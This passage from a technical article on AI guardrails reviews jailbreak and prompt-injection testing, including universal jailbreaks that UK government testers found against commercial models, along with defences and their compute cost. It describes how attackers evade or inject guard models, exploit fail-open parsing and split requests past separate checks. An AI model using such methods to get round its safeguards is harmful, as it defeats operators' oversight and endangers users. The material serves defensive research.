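Among the seven guards with 7 to 9 billion parameters, accuracy ranged from 38.0% to 85.3%, so parameter count was a poor predictor of detection in this test. Size may still affect detection, because the guards also differed in age, training data and the policies they were built to apply.

### Fixed and adaptive tests

Young's test was fixed, meaning that every guard received the same prompts once each, regardless of its earlier answers. Fixed tests take few resources to run, anyone can repeat them, and all guards face the same conditions. In an adaptive test, the attacker changes the attack based on the system's responses. The result depends on the attacker's skill, time and budget, so testers often report how much effort a successful attack took.

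Three of the nine methods in the comparison by Wang and colleagues were adaptive. One was the multi-turn method whose success rate the four guardrails failed to reduce. Another never got past Prompt Guard when that guardrail protected Llama 3, but this failure shows only that one attacker with a particular budget found no way through.

Developers have started moving away from fixed tests. Before launching GPT-5.4, OpenAI replaced its older jailbreak benchmark with conversations in which the attacker can probe, adapt and escalate. It reports the model's worst-case success rate. But for prompt injection, the GPT-5.5 system card still describes a test with known attacks.

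These figures describe the protected model more than its guardrails. For example, OpenAI estimates from user traffic that about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's conversation turns might break its harassment policy. OpenAI says this estimate leaves out all other safety layers, and it expects the rate in actual use to be lower. The difference between the two rates would directly measure what those layers contribute.

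For its later model GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports spending more than 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work across many harmful requests. One A100, an NVIDIA data-centre chip, would need about 80 years to do that much computing. Human experts and outside testers also looked for gaps, and the automated search continues after release. The number of hours does not measure how many attacks still succeed.

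### Tests of deployed safeguards

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests the safeguards of commercial systems by attacking them with the developers' cooperation. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, the institute's experts found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested. The answers they obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

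However, the effort required had grown. The institute compared two leading systems released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in the first system, and more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, to develop a new attack on the second. The institute expects a novice to take far longer.

Protection also varied widely. Basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent systems, and attacks were often much easier to find outside biology. The institute notes that developers may build an additional monitoring model for only one category of misuse, which leaves the other categories less protected. Capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attacks from a public competition, so more capable models were not reliably safer. The institute concludes that a system's safeguards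 depend mostly on the effort and money its developer puts into them.

A test in 2026 gave a similar result for GPT-5.5's safeguards against malicious hacking. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute's experts developed a universal jailbreak in six hours. The jailbreak obtained forbidden content for every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in tasks where the model worked as an agent over several turns, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked.

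This exchange is normal practice for the UK AI Security Institute. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's attack team, says in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that companies try to fix the problems and report back. In February 2026, the institute announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

These results concern whole systems. A commercial service may combine refusal training, several classifiers and account bans, and a successful jailbreak has to get past everything that was active in the test. When an attack takes 7 hours instead of 10 minutes, the times alone do not show how much of the increase is due to a guardrail model. The UK AI Security Institute can isolate layers to some extent, because developers let it disable their filters. In one capability test, it had the developers' cyber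 classifiers switched off to measure what the models themselves could do. Running the same attacks with the classifiers on and off would measure how much the guardrails contribute.

In a 2026 case study by the UK AI Security Institute, the choice of attack policy (the strategy the simulated attacker follows) could make even a test of a single monitor misleading. A monitor that looks reliable against one strategy may be unreliable against another.

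### Injection has not been measured separately from evasion

None of these tests measures how often text changes a guard's verdict by manipulating the guard itself. The two studies of guard models count wrong verdicts without establishing their cause, and the institute counts harmful answers from the whole system. HiddenLayer's demonstration against OpenAI's Guardrails framework targeted the judge, but the company reported no failure rate.

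A controlled comparison could separate evasion from injection. The experimenter would give a guard the same harmful requests in three forms: alone, with irrelevant text added, and with text of equal length addressed to the guard. If the guard passed 20% of the requests alone, 24% with irrelevant text and 39% with text addressed to it, the first 20% would be evasion, because nothing in those requests is addressed to the guard. The next 4 points would come from adding text of any kind, and the remaining 15 from injection. The experimenter would also need to check that the protected model still answers the altered requests.

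Such a comparison should record scores as well as verdicts, because a count of verdicts misses any shift too small to cross the threshold. It also needs to cover web pages, emails and tool results. Neither study of guard models included a test of that kind.

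## Making a guardrail harder to inject

None of those tests isolates guardrail injection, so the evidence on how to prevent it comes mostly from related problems. Researchers have tried defences on language models that grade translations, on assistants that receive conflicting instructions, and on complete guardrail systems under attack. Some of these defences change the guardrail's input or training, while others limit the damage when its verdict is wrong.

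### Marking the inspected text

The defence that takes the least computing is to mark where the inspected text begins and ends. The markers must be hard to forge, because an attacker who knows the closing marker can include it in a message and make the text after it appear to come from the operator.

Operators can choose which parts of a prompt Amazon Bedrock Guardrails inspects by wrapping each part in a tag, which has a reserved prefix and a suffix of up to 20 letters and digits. AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content* recommends a new random suffix for every request, because a user who knows a static tag could close it early and put malicious content after it. The service does not process text outside the tags. A suffix of eight random lower-case letters and digits has 36⁸ possible values, about 2.8 trillion, so guessing it is impractical.

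A random suffix costs almost nothing, and tagging can lower the bill because the service checks less text. But the operator has to tag the right text. In one of its examples, AWS leaves search results from trusted documentation untagged. If an operator did the same with results from the open web, an indirect prompt injection could get through unchecked. Another AWS API uses a configuration field instead of tags. This boundary is harder to forge because users can't close the field by typing.

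The service's filter for prompt attacks also needs tags to avoid flagging the developer's system prompt. Like an attack that tries to override it, the system prompt contains instructions for how the model should behave, so AWS has the filter evaluate only the tagged input.

Operators can also use random tags to show a model which instructions to follow. AWS's *Best practices to avoid prompt injection attacks* reports that this helped against forged tags, but gives no figures. AWS's *Prompt injection security* makes customers responsible for removing or escaping special characters in a user's text before it reaches the model. Otherwise the text might contain the characters that a system uses as markers.

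Developers don't always take these precautions. Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, examined 496 places where 40 popular open-source AI agents call a language model. In 27 of the agents, they found at least one place where the program altered the input or inserted it without proper delimiters.

An unforgeable marker shows where the text ends, but the text can still influence the guardrail's verdict. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) tested several defences on language models that score machine translations. It counted an attack as successful if the score rose by more than the change in the translation's quality justified. Without a defence, roughly 60% of attacks succeeded.

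| Defence | Change in attack success | Normal judging retained |
|---|---|---|
| Delimiters around the text | +1.4 points | 93.4% |
| Instructions repeated after the text | +4.1 points | 92.2% |
| Extra instructions to the judge | +2.1 points | 93.0% |
| Structured format with reserved markers | −6.5 points | 84.1% |
| Re-tokenisation | −42.9 points | 29.7% |
| Separate language model as detector | −32.4 points | 66.7% |

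Delimiters, repeated instructions and extra instructions didn't reduce attacks. Re-tokenisation, which splits the text into different tokens than usual, blocked most attacks, but it disrupted the scoring of ordinary translations so badly that a guard using it would be useless. The separate detector had the best balance, although it needed an extra model call and accepted only two thirds of harmless inputs.

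These judges rate quality on a scale, so an attack counts as successful even if it raises the score only slightly. Many such rises would not cross a guard's threshold, so the figures may overstate how often the same attacks would change a safety verdict. Even so, the figures give little reason to rely on delimiters alone.

The structured format in the table is adapted from StruQ, which also trains the model to respect the format's markers. The adaptation omits that training, which may explain its small and uneven effect. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) also warns that a model may not respect such markers without fine-tuning on them.

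### Training a guard to keep its verdict

An instruction hierarchy ranks the sources of text in a prompt by authority. OpenAI's order is the system message, the developer's message, the user's message and finally the output of tools. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define it formally. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses and Cᵢ the set of responses that role i would accept. Starting with the highest role,

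Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that set is not empty; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

For a guard, the operator's policy ranks high and the inspected text ranks lowest. Suppose the policy requires the verdict "unsafe" for a certain request, so B₁ contains only "unsafe". If the request also demands the verdict "safe", its set contains only "safe". The two sets don't overlap, so the guard should ignore the demand, but it should still read the request as evidence of what the user wants.

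Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini, a general-purpose OpenAI model, to follow this hierarchy. Each training task had a high-priority instruction and a short program that checked the answer against that instruction alone, so the lower-priority message could not change which answer was correct. An attacker model wrote that message, tried it on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revised it up to a fixed limit. The researchers then rewarded GPT-5-Mini for answers that passed the check. In some tasks, GPT-5-Mini had to find an item in a message and return it in a fixed format from a short list of options, which resembles a guard's work.

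Average robustness across 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. The experimenters also paid 127 people to attack the models and offered a bounty, usually $510, split among those who broke a given task. These testers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one, even though they averaged 33 attempts per task against the original and 52 against the trained one.

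Guo and colleagues then also used the trained model as an output monitor that judged whether each answer respected the hierarchy. With the monitor, testers succeeded on about 19 of 268 tasks (7.1%), compared with 31 of 265 without it. The difference just misses the usual 95% standard for statistical significance. Of the study's results, this one is the most relevant to guards, because the monitor's only job was to judge. However, the monitor was the same model as the one it checked, so the two probably shared weaknesses.

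The training barely reduced the model's scientific ability, but its win rate as a chat assistant against an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%. A guard doesn't chat, so this loss would matter less, but false positives would matter more. When Guo and colleagues left out the tasks that penalise needless refusals, robustness rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the helpfulness score fell from 77.3% to 61.3% because the model had partly learned to refuse anything that resembled an attack.

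Developers can apply the same idea directly to a guard, through adversarial training. They take an example x with the correct label y, add text a that addresses the guard, and keep the label. The guard G, with parameters θ, then learns from the additions that mislead it most:

minimise over θ the average of max over a of L(G_θ(x + a), y)

Here L is the loss, which rises as the guard gives less probability to the correct label. In the earlier example, added text lowered the margin of a harmful request from 2 to −1. This raises the usual loss, −ln p(unsafe), from 0.13 to 1.31, so training strongly counteracts the effect of the added text.

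If the operator's policy also forbids injection attempts, an otherwise harmless request that contains one should be labelled "unsafe" in the training data. The data must also include harmless articles that quote such attempts, labelled "safe", or the guard will learn to block every text that mentions a guardrail.

A trained model can still be vulnerable to attacks unlike those in its training data. In Guo and colleagues' tests, an attacker model that learned from its attempts against the trained GPT-5-Mini gradually became more successful, though more slowly when the output monitor was active. Operators who rent a guard over the internet usually can't retrain it. The gains from training were measured on a general-purpose model, and a narrow guard may gain more or less.

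Extra instructions in the prompt may no longer help once a model has this training. Repeating the operator's instructions after the user's text improved the original GPT-5-Mini, in contrast to the result for translation judges. For the trained version, further gains from such measures were small and came with more capability loss, and some measures lowered robustness.

### Reading a valid verdict

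A guard that writes free text doesn't always give a usable answer. *ThinkGuard* (2025), a paper on reasoning guardrails, shows Llama Guard 2 adding repeated and conflicting labels to its verdict, and Aegis Guard adding irrelevant political text. A program that searches such output for the word "safe" may find it in the wrong place, or inside the word "unsafe".

Operators can avoid this by reading the scores of the two possible verdicts, as ShieldGemma's sample code does. *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026) tested two guards this way, with one pass through the model and no generated text. But the program must read the scores at the right position. One of the guards wrote two line breaks before its verdict, so reading the scores at the first position gave a measured block rate of zero, although the guard blocked almost everything.

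They now add up the probabilities of the two labels at the position they read, and treat a total that isn't close to 1 as a format failure. Operators could use the same check while a guard is running. In the earlier ShieldGemma example, where "Yes" had a probability of 0.001 and "No" 0.002, the total is 0.003, so there is no valid verdict. The check catches text that stops the guard from answering with either label, but not text that shifts probability from one label to the other.

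The operator must also decide what happens when the guardrail returns no valid verdict. *PolicyGuard* (2026), a design for checking what developers send to AI coding tools, fails closed, meaning it blocks the prompt if the classifier takes longer than 10 seconds, a network error occurs, or the answer doesn't contain a recognised decision. The reasoning is that leaked data cannot be recovered, while a wrongly blocked prompt only inconveniences a developer.

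Many systems fail open instead, sometimes unintentionally. Weng and colleagues found that 30 of the 40 agents did so in at least one place. STORM, a program that writes research articles, asks a model whether a topic is appropriate and tells it to answer exactly "Yes." or "No." But it rejects the topic only if the reply begins with a capitalised "No", so a refusal or a lower-case "no" counts as approval.

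Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, has an optional check in which a model decides whether a proposed action complies with a security policy. The function that handles the model's reply can finish in six ways, and five of them allow the action, including when the reply is empty, when the program cannot parse it, and when the request to the model fails. Two later safeguards would block the action if they received an error, but the function has already turned the error into an ordinary approval.

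It is less clear how often this defect leads to a successful attack. Weng and colleagues identified 146 cases of failing open and judged 23 of them exploitable, but fixing the missing check would have weakened the attack in only one of those 23. The others were exploitable for different reasons. Still, the fix is small, and a system that fails open gives an attacker the extra option of making the guard answer badly instead of making it answer "safe". In Young's tests, some guards replied like chat assistants, which suggests that this could matter.

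Failing closed reduces availability. If a guardrail times out on 0.5% of 100,000 harmless requests, the system blocks 500 of them. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, wrong verdicts would block only about 100. An operator can block fewer harmless requests by repeating the check after a timeout, but those requests then take longer.

### Checking everything the protected model sees

A guardrail can't check text it never receives. According to AWS's *Create your guardrail*, the content filters in Amazon's service check prompts and responses but not the model's reasoning, the text that some models write before their answer. Gaps also arise when a program handles the same kind of output in several ways. SWE-agent, which repairs software, is supposed to allow only one action per reply, but Weng and colleagues found that it enforces this rule for only one of the model's reply formats. In 28 of the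 40 agents, they found checks that covered only some paths through the program.

An attacker can get past separate checks on input and output by splitting or disguising harmful material so that neither the request nor the answer looks harmful alone. Cunningham and colleagues found this weakness in Anthropic's earlier guardrails and tested whether an exchange classifier would reduce it.

They compared two systems. The older design had an input classifier, fine-tuned from the language model Claude Haiku 3.5, and a smaller output classifier. The new design replaced both with one exchange classifier, fine-tuned from the same model, which also checked the prompt before the answer began. Both systems were trained on artificial examples about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and both used the WildChat threshold described earlier.

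Testers then looked for universal jailbreaks that would work on eight forbidden questions. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it obtained harmful answers, by the grading standard described earlier, to more than five of the questions.

| | Separate input and output checks | Exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Test queries | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 |
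| Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | 0.0187 | 0.0089 |
| Attacks that worked on all eight questions | 4 | 1 |
| Reported time to find such an attack | 27 hours on average | 100 hours |
| Refusals of real traffic | 0.073% | 0.038% |
| Relative computing cost | 100% | 150% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, reports that successful jailbreaking attempts fell by more than half. The rates do differ by that much, but they are based on very few cases. If the two systems were equally vulnerable and the 15 vulnerabilities were distributed at random in proportion to the number of queries, the exchange classifier would still have had two or fewer about a quarter of the time.

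Anthropic's next system also judged whole exchanges and had almost the same rate, with 5 vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, which makes chance a less likely explanation. But that test used different questions and a different reward scheme.

The gain may have other causes. The exchange classifier protected Claude Opus 4, while the older system protected Claude Sonnet 3.7. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to make little difference, because earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. The new system also used a larger model to judge the output, which is why it needed 50% more compute. Some of the gain may come from that model's size rather than from reading both sides of the exchange. A test with classifiers of equal size would separate the two effects.

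Wider coverage also exposes the guardrail to more of the attacker's text. An exchange classifier reads the user's message as well as the output, whereas a user can influence an output-only check only through what the protected model writes. The testers were free to try any approach, including text aimed at the classifier, so the lower rate suggests that the benefit of wider coverage outweighed this exposure.

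Extra text can reduce a guardrail's accuracy even when nobody intends harm. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* found that adding a single harmless, irrelevant document to the context of five guardrails changed some of their verdicts and made them significantly less accurate. An operator could avoid this by checking each retrieved document separately. But that requires more checks, and they would miss harm that appears only when two texts are read together, which the exchange classifier was meant to catch.

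### Combining guardrails with different errors

Overlapping errors weaken a pair of guardrails just as they weaken a guard and its protected model. If the guardrails miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the same attacks, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that gets past both is

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If one guardrail misses 30% of attacks and a second misses 20%, 6% of attacks get past both when their errors are independent (ρ = 0). At a correlation of 0.5, about 15% get past both. If every attack that the second guardrail misses also gets past the first, the figure is 20%, and the weaker first guardrail stops no additional attacks.

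*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested whether guardrails with different designs make different errors. It used seven safeguards around the model Vicuna-7B, including a guard model with 8 billion parameters, two activation probes and a filter for improbable text. An automated search attacked each safeguard separately, using 100 harmful requests, and the paper compared which requests succeeded against which safeguards.

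The correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, excluding pairs with the guard model. Most of this overlap came from some requests being easier to get answered than others, rather than from a weakness the safeguards share. Even with no safeguard, two runs of the same search against Vicuna had a correlation of 0.62. The experiment therefore couldn't show that any particular pair of safeguards tends to fail together or that the safeguards are independent.

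The guard model reduced attack success from 74% to 3%, while five of the other six safeguards had no clear effect. The guard model's result depended on the attacker, though, as a different search with a thirtieth of the budget succeeded against it 19% of the time.

Adding safeguards also increased wrong refusals. Alotaibi and Ahmed would have expected the full set to refuse 60% of harmless test requests, based on measurements of each safeguard alone, but it refused 83%. The six safeguards without the guard model also let through a share of attacks 10 percentage points higher than expected from the separate measurements. Operators therefore need to test the combination they intend to deploy.

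Voting is another way to combine models. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) tested attacks on language models that compare the quality of answers. Against the weakest judge, Google's Gemma-3-4B, up to 73.8% of attacks succeeded. A majority vote of seven models from different families reduced this to 19.3%.

By Condorcet's theorem, voting should help when judges err independently and each is right more than half the time. With seven such judges, the majority is right about 97% of the time if each is right 80% of the time, but only 29% of the time if each is right 40% of the time. Under attack, Gemma-3-4B was right less than half the time, and Maloyan attributes the gain to the variety of models in the committee. But a committee also improves on its weakest member if the other members are simply better judges. Comparing the committee with its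 best member would show how much the variety itself contributed. The committee also requires seven judgements instead of one.

The most useful difference between guardrails for resisting injection may be how they process text. Text that instructs a language-model guard to allow a request may have no effect on a small classifier, or may even make it more likely to flag the request. Activation probes may add similar variety. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe's scores agreed less with a separate classifier's scores than two such classifiers' scores agreed with each other.

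### Limits that no verdict can lift

An operator can also limit what the protected model can do after the guardrail gives a wrong verdict. Weng and colleagues distinguish three strengths of restriction. If an agent must not delete files, the developer can say so in the prompt, which works only while the model follows the prompt. The developer can instead have the program reject delete commands, which works unless the check has a bug. The strongest restriction is to run the agent without any tool or permission for deleting files, so neither an injected instruction nor a manipulated guardrail can make it delete one.

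Developers rarely choose the last option, which made up only 7.6% of the restrictions that Weng and colleagues found. Where the researchers judged this option necessary, the programs used it in 25% of cases, relied on a code check in 40% and on the prompt in 8%, and had no matching restriction in 27%. Language models did most of this analysis under human review, so what counts as necessary is partly a matter of judgement.

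Weng and colleagues found 60 defects that an attacker or a model error could exploit because of a missing restriction, and triggered 38 of them in running software. A small change to the code stopped all 38. One of them needed no attacker, because in all five runs the agent JARVIS chose a tool the program had not offered it, and the program accepted the choice.

Maloyan built such limits into the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI agents to tools. A table lists the tool calls allowed in each session, and a cryptographic signature shows whether anyone has altered a call. The software checks both without using a language model, in less than 0.1 milliseconds per call. Together with several other measures, including an isolated environment for code the agent writes, these checks lowered the average attack success rate across 847 test scenarios from 53.7% to 12.4%.

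Attacks can still succeed by misusing an action the agent needs. An email assistant must be able to send messages, so an injected instruction could make it send private information to the wrong person. The operator can restrict the recipients or ask the user to approve each message, though this makes the assistant less convenient. Cline, another coding agent in Weng and colleagues' study, asks the user to approve tool calls. A chatbot that only outputs text has no actions to restrict, so a jailbreak succeeds once it gets a harmful answer past the guardrail.

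## How much computation a guardrail adds

Some of these defences, such as the exchange classifier and the committee of seven judges, need more computation than a single small check. The amount of computation a guardrail adds depends on its size relative to the protected model, how many times it processes the same text, and how much text it generates before its verdict.

### Counting operations

A language model with N parameters needs about 2N arithmetic operations per token, because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Cunningham and colleagues use this rule to estimate that Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with about 4 billion parameters, needs about 8 billion operations per token. The rule is the same for tokens that a model reads and tokens that it writes. For a guard with n parameters and a protected model with N, the factor of 2 cancels:

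compute overhead = (n × tokens the guard processes) / (N × tokens the protected model processes)

Suppose the protected model has 70 billion parameters and the guard has 8 billion. A user sends a prompt of 2,000 tokens and receives an answer of 500. The protected model processes 2,500 tokens, which takes 350 trillion operations. If the guard reads the prompt and the answer once, it needs 40 trillion, so the overhead is 11%.

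With separate input and output checks, the guard first reads the 2,000 prompt tokens and later the whole exchange of 2,500, for a total of 4,500 tokens and an overhead of 21%. If the output check read only the answer, the overhead would stay at 11%.

A guard that checks the answer while the protected model is still writing has to run many times. Suppose it runs after every 50 answer tokens and rereads the whole exchange each time. It reads 2,050 tokens in the first check and 2,500 in the tenth, for a total of 22,750 over the ten checks. The guard then does more arithmetic than the model it protects, although it has about a ninth of the parameters.

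| Type of check | Tokens the guard processes | Operations | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole exchange, once | 2,500 | 40 trillion | 11% |
| Separate input and output checks | 4,500 | 72 trillion | 21% |
| Every 50 answer tokens, no cache | 22,750 | 364 trillion | 104% |
| Every 50 answer tokens, with a cache | 2,500 | 40 trillion | 11% |

The 2N rule leaves out the work of relating each token to the tokens before it, which grows with the length of the text. For an exchange of 2,500 tokens this adds a few per cent, but for a document of 100,000 tokens it can exceed all the other computation. Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and N then counts only that part. If the 70-billion-parameter model used 20 billion parameters per token, a single reading by the same guard would add 40% instead of 11%.

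### What a cache saves

In the last row of the table, the guard caches its earlier results and processes only the new tokens. It can do this because the vector at each position depends only on the text up to that point, so adding text at the end doesn't change those results. In the example, the guard reads the prompt and the first 50 answer tokens, then 50 more at each of the nine remaining checks, which brings the total back to 2,500.

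The more often a guard checks, the more computation a cache saves. Without a cache, checking after every answer token would process about 1.1 million tokens and take 51 times the protected model's computation. With a cache, the overhead would still be 11%. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's first system of this kind, whose output classifier gave a new score after every token and relied on cached results to keep the added computation low. The later exchange classifier checks the answer in batches of tokens and also depends on caching.

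How much a cache saves also depends on the layout of the guard's prompt. Whenever the conversation grows, the guard must reprocess any text after it, such as the question in Llama Guard's template or the policy and question in ShieldGemma's. If the policy and question are 300 tokens long, ten checks add 3,000 tokens, and the overhead rises from 11% to 25%. Sharma and colleagues avoided this by adding a small output layer that turns the vector at any position into a score, so their output classifier needs no closing question. Because the policy is the same for every request, putting it at the start of the prompt lets the guard process it once for all users.

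A cache takes up memory. Suppose an 8-billion-parameter guard has 32 layers and stores 2,048 numbers per layer for each token, at two bytes per number. The cache for an exchange of 2,500 tokens then takes up about 0.33 gigabytes. Fifty simultaneous exchanges need about 16 gigabytes, as much as the guard's parameters. If the memory runs out, the guard has to discard some caches and process those exchanges again.

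### From operations to money and memory

An operator pays for chips, and the same number of operations can occupy a chip for very different lengths of time. At every step, the chip loads the model's parameters from memory. One load serves all 2,000 tokens of the prompt during prefill, but only one new token for each answer in progress during decode. Servers spread each load over more tokens by working on many users' answers at once, but generating a token still usually costs the operator more than reading one.

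Higher prices for output tokens favour guards that only read. Suppose an output token costs five times as much as an input token for a model of the same size. The guard that reads the exchange once then adds about 6% to the bill, not 11%, because much of the bill is for the protected model's output. If the guard also writes a 300-token analysis, its cost rises by 60%, although its operations rise by only 12%.

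The guard also occupies memory even when idle. At two bytes per parameter, the protected model in the example takes 140 gigabytes and the guard takes 16. Two chips with 80 gigabytes each would hold both and leave only 4 gigabytes for caches. An operator who needs more cache space has to add a third chip, which is 50% more hardware for 11% more operations. A large operator can reduce this overhead by sharing one guard among several copies of the protected model.

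Wang and colleagues measured memory in the comparison of guardrails described earlier. They define memory overhead as a difference between two peaks:

memory overhead = peak GPU memory with the guardrail − peak GPU memory without it

GuardReasoner, the reasoning guardrail, had the highest memory overhead, and the small classifier Prompt Guard had almost none. The scaled scores imply that Llama Guard added a little under 30% as much memory as GuardReasoner and that WildGuard added about 60%. Llama Guard and WildGuard both have 7 billion parameters, so the difference probably comes from the precision of the stored numbers or how the software reserves memory.

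A defence can add little memory but a lot of computation. SmoothLLM, another method in the comparison, makes several slightly altered copies of a prompt and compares the protected model's answers to them. It adds no memory because it needs no second model, but each extra answer takes about as much computation as the original one. GradSafe, which analyses how the protected model's parameters would respond to a prompt, also needs no second model, but it used more memory than several guards that load an entire language model.

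### Shares that developers have reported

Sharma and colleagues estimate that Anthropic's 2025 guardrail added 23.7% to the cost of running the model it protected, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The guardrail consisted of an input classifier and an output classifier, both fine-tuned from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers sampled real requests to Claude and applied estimated costs for each token read and each token written, assuming efficient caching. They did not measure a running service, and the added cost could be higher if caching were less efficient.

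With this overhead, the system blocked more than 95% of automated jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons, compared with 14% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone. Sharma and colleagues also tried Claude 3.5 Sonnet as an LLM judge, with three different prompts. All three added more computation than the system did and blocked fewer attacks. By the operation count, a judge as large as the protected model adds 100% if it reads the exchange once.

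In an earlier prototype, tested on a sample of prompts from human testers, the input classifier alone reduced attack success from about 14% to 2%, and adding the output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. In the worked case, an input check alone adds 9% to the computation and both checks add 21%. If the same overhead applied to the prototype, the second check would more than double it and stop most of the attacks that got past the first.

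A smaller guard would need less computation, but it would probably also detect fewer attacks. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers of five sizes on the same amount of data, and the larger ones consistently resisted more attacks. Because the training was the same, this is better evidence about the effect of size than Young's comparison of guards from different developers, at least for one family of models.

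The exchange classifier in Anthropic's later comparison used 50% more compute than the separate classifiers, so it would have added about 36% if the separate classifiers had also added 23.7%. Anthropic's later designs add far less computation because they run the more compute-intensive classifier only on suspicious traffic.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) reports that safety reasoning took as much as 16% of total compute in some recent launches. This figure refers to Safety Reasoner, an internal reasoning guardrail that applies written policies. Anthropic reports overhead as a percentage of the protected model's compute, while OpenAI uses the total, so the figures need to be converted before they are compared. Anthropic's overhead of 23.7% is 23.7 / 123.7, or about 19%, of the total for model and guardrail together.

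The 16% figure is the top of a range and probably reflects a temporary peak. OpenAI says it often starts a launch with stricter policies and relatively large amounts of compute for checking, then adjusts the policies as it learns more about the risks. The figure also leaves out the smaller classifiers that select what Safety Reasoner reviews. Both companies' numbers date from 2025, and their systems may have changed since then.

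### What written reasoning costs

Reasoning guardrails take a lot of computation mainly because they generate a lot of text. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) describes one example, called ARBITER. This guard writes the strongest case that a prompt is safe, then the strongest case that it is unsafe, and then a short comparison of the two. It then gives a verdict and lists any phrases that made the prompt unsafe.

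On a single NVIDIA H100 chip, ARBITER took 0.664 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.067 seconds for a version without reasoning. Throughput fell from 15.02 prompts per second to 1.51. At those rates, checking 1,000 prompts per second would require about 67 chips without reasoning and about 662 with it.

ARBITER's developers limit its written analysis to 88 tokens, with 24 for each of the two cases and 40 for the comparison. If the guard uses all 88, each one adds about 7 milliseconds. The analysis increases the measured time tenfold, though it adds about 18% to the operations if the guard's instructions and the prompt total 500 tokens. Time increases more than operations because the guard reads its input in bulk but writes the analysis one token at a time.

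Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) found a smaller slowdown in *Safety Through Reasoning*, a study of how to train such guards. Guards without reasoning took 0.019 seconds on average. Unrestricted reasoning increased that time by 170.7%, to about 0.051 seconds, and reasoning limited to one sentence increased it by 34.9%, to about 0.026 seconds.

Batching probably explains much of the gap between the two studies. Sreedhar and colleagues used eight chips and software that groups incoming requests, so one load of the parameters served several prompts. ARBITER's throughput figures are almost exactly 1 divided by its times per prompt, which suggests it handled one prompt at a time. A busy service would batch its requests, so the tenfold penalty probably overstates the extra hardware such a service needs. A service with little traffic has less to batch and may come closer to ARBITER's figures.

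### What written reasoning gains

Islam and colleagues report detection as an F1 score, which combines two shares. Recall, r, is the share of harmful prompts that the guard flags, and precision, p, is the share of flagged prompts that really are harmful:

F1 = 2pr / (p + r)

They trained versions of the same 8-billion-parameter model on three datasets and tested each version on all three. The scores below, out of 100, compare a version without reasoning to the full ARBITER.

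| Trained on | Tested on AEGIS2.0 | Tested on WildGuardMix | Tested on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | 83.9 → 87.1 | 82.8 → 84.4 | 71.5 → 71.9 |
| WildGuardMix | 81.7 → 81.9 | 88.0 → 88.9 | 71.9 → 68.8 |
| ToxicChat | 73.7 → 80.1 | 70.3 → 73.9 | 81.3 → 82.2 |

ARBITER scores higher in eight of the nine cases, and its average gain across all nine is 1.5 points. The largest gains, 6.3 and 3.7 points, are for the guard trained on ToxicChat and tested on other data. The guard trained on WildGuardMix loses 3.2 points on ToxicChat and gains less than 1 point elsewhere.

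These gains may not come from reasoning. ARBITER also uses a new training method that gives the verdict more weight than the long analysis before it, whereas the version without reasoning had ordinary training. When Islam and colleagues trained reasoning guards the ordinary way, those guards scored lower than the one without reasoning in 17 of 18 comparisons. The gains clearly required the new method, but the study doesn't include a guard that uses it without reasoning. Such a guard might achieve much of the gain in a tenth of the time.

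Other comparisons also show modest benefits from writing an analysis. WildGuard, which writes none, scores 88.9 on the WildGuardMix test, while ARBITER averages 89.1 over three training runs. In the jailbreak tests by Wang and colleagues, GuardReasoner outperformed WildGuard as an input check by less than 1 percentage point on Llama 3 and about 3 points on Vicuna. An operator would have to decide whether those differences justify GuardReasoner's higher memory use and longer delay.

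Reasoning is easier to justify when the policy is new. Sreedhar and colleagues found that reasoning helped guards apply custom policies that their training had not covered. OpenAI recommends gpt-oss-safeguard, its open reasoning guardrail, for emerging harms or those for which an operator has too few examples to train a classifier.

For a stable policy with plenty of examples, a trained classifier may need less computation and perform better. OpenAI says classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. *Technical report: Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* gives F1 scores on ToxicChat of 79.9 for the 20-billion-parameter version and 79.3 for the 120-billion-parameter version, so the larger model did no better on that test. Islam and colleagues list 82.2 for ToxicChat-T5-Large, a classifier that writes no analysis but had the advantage of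 training on data from the same source as the test.

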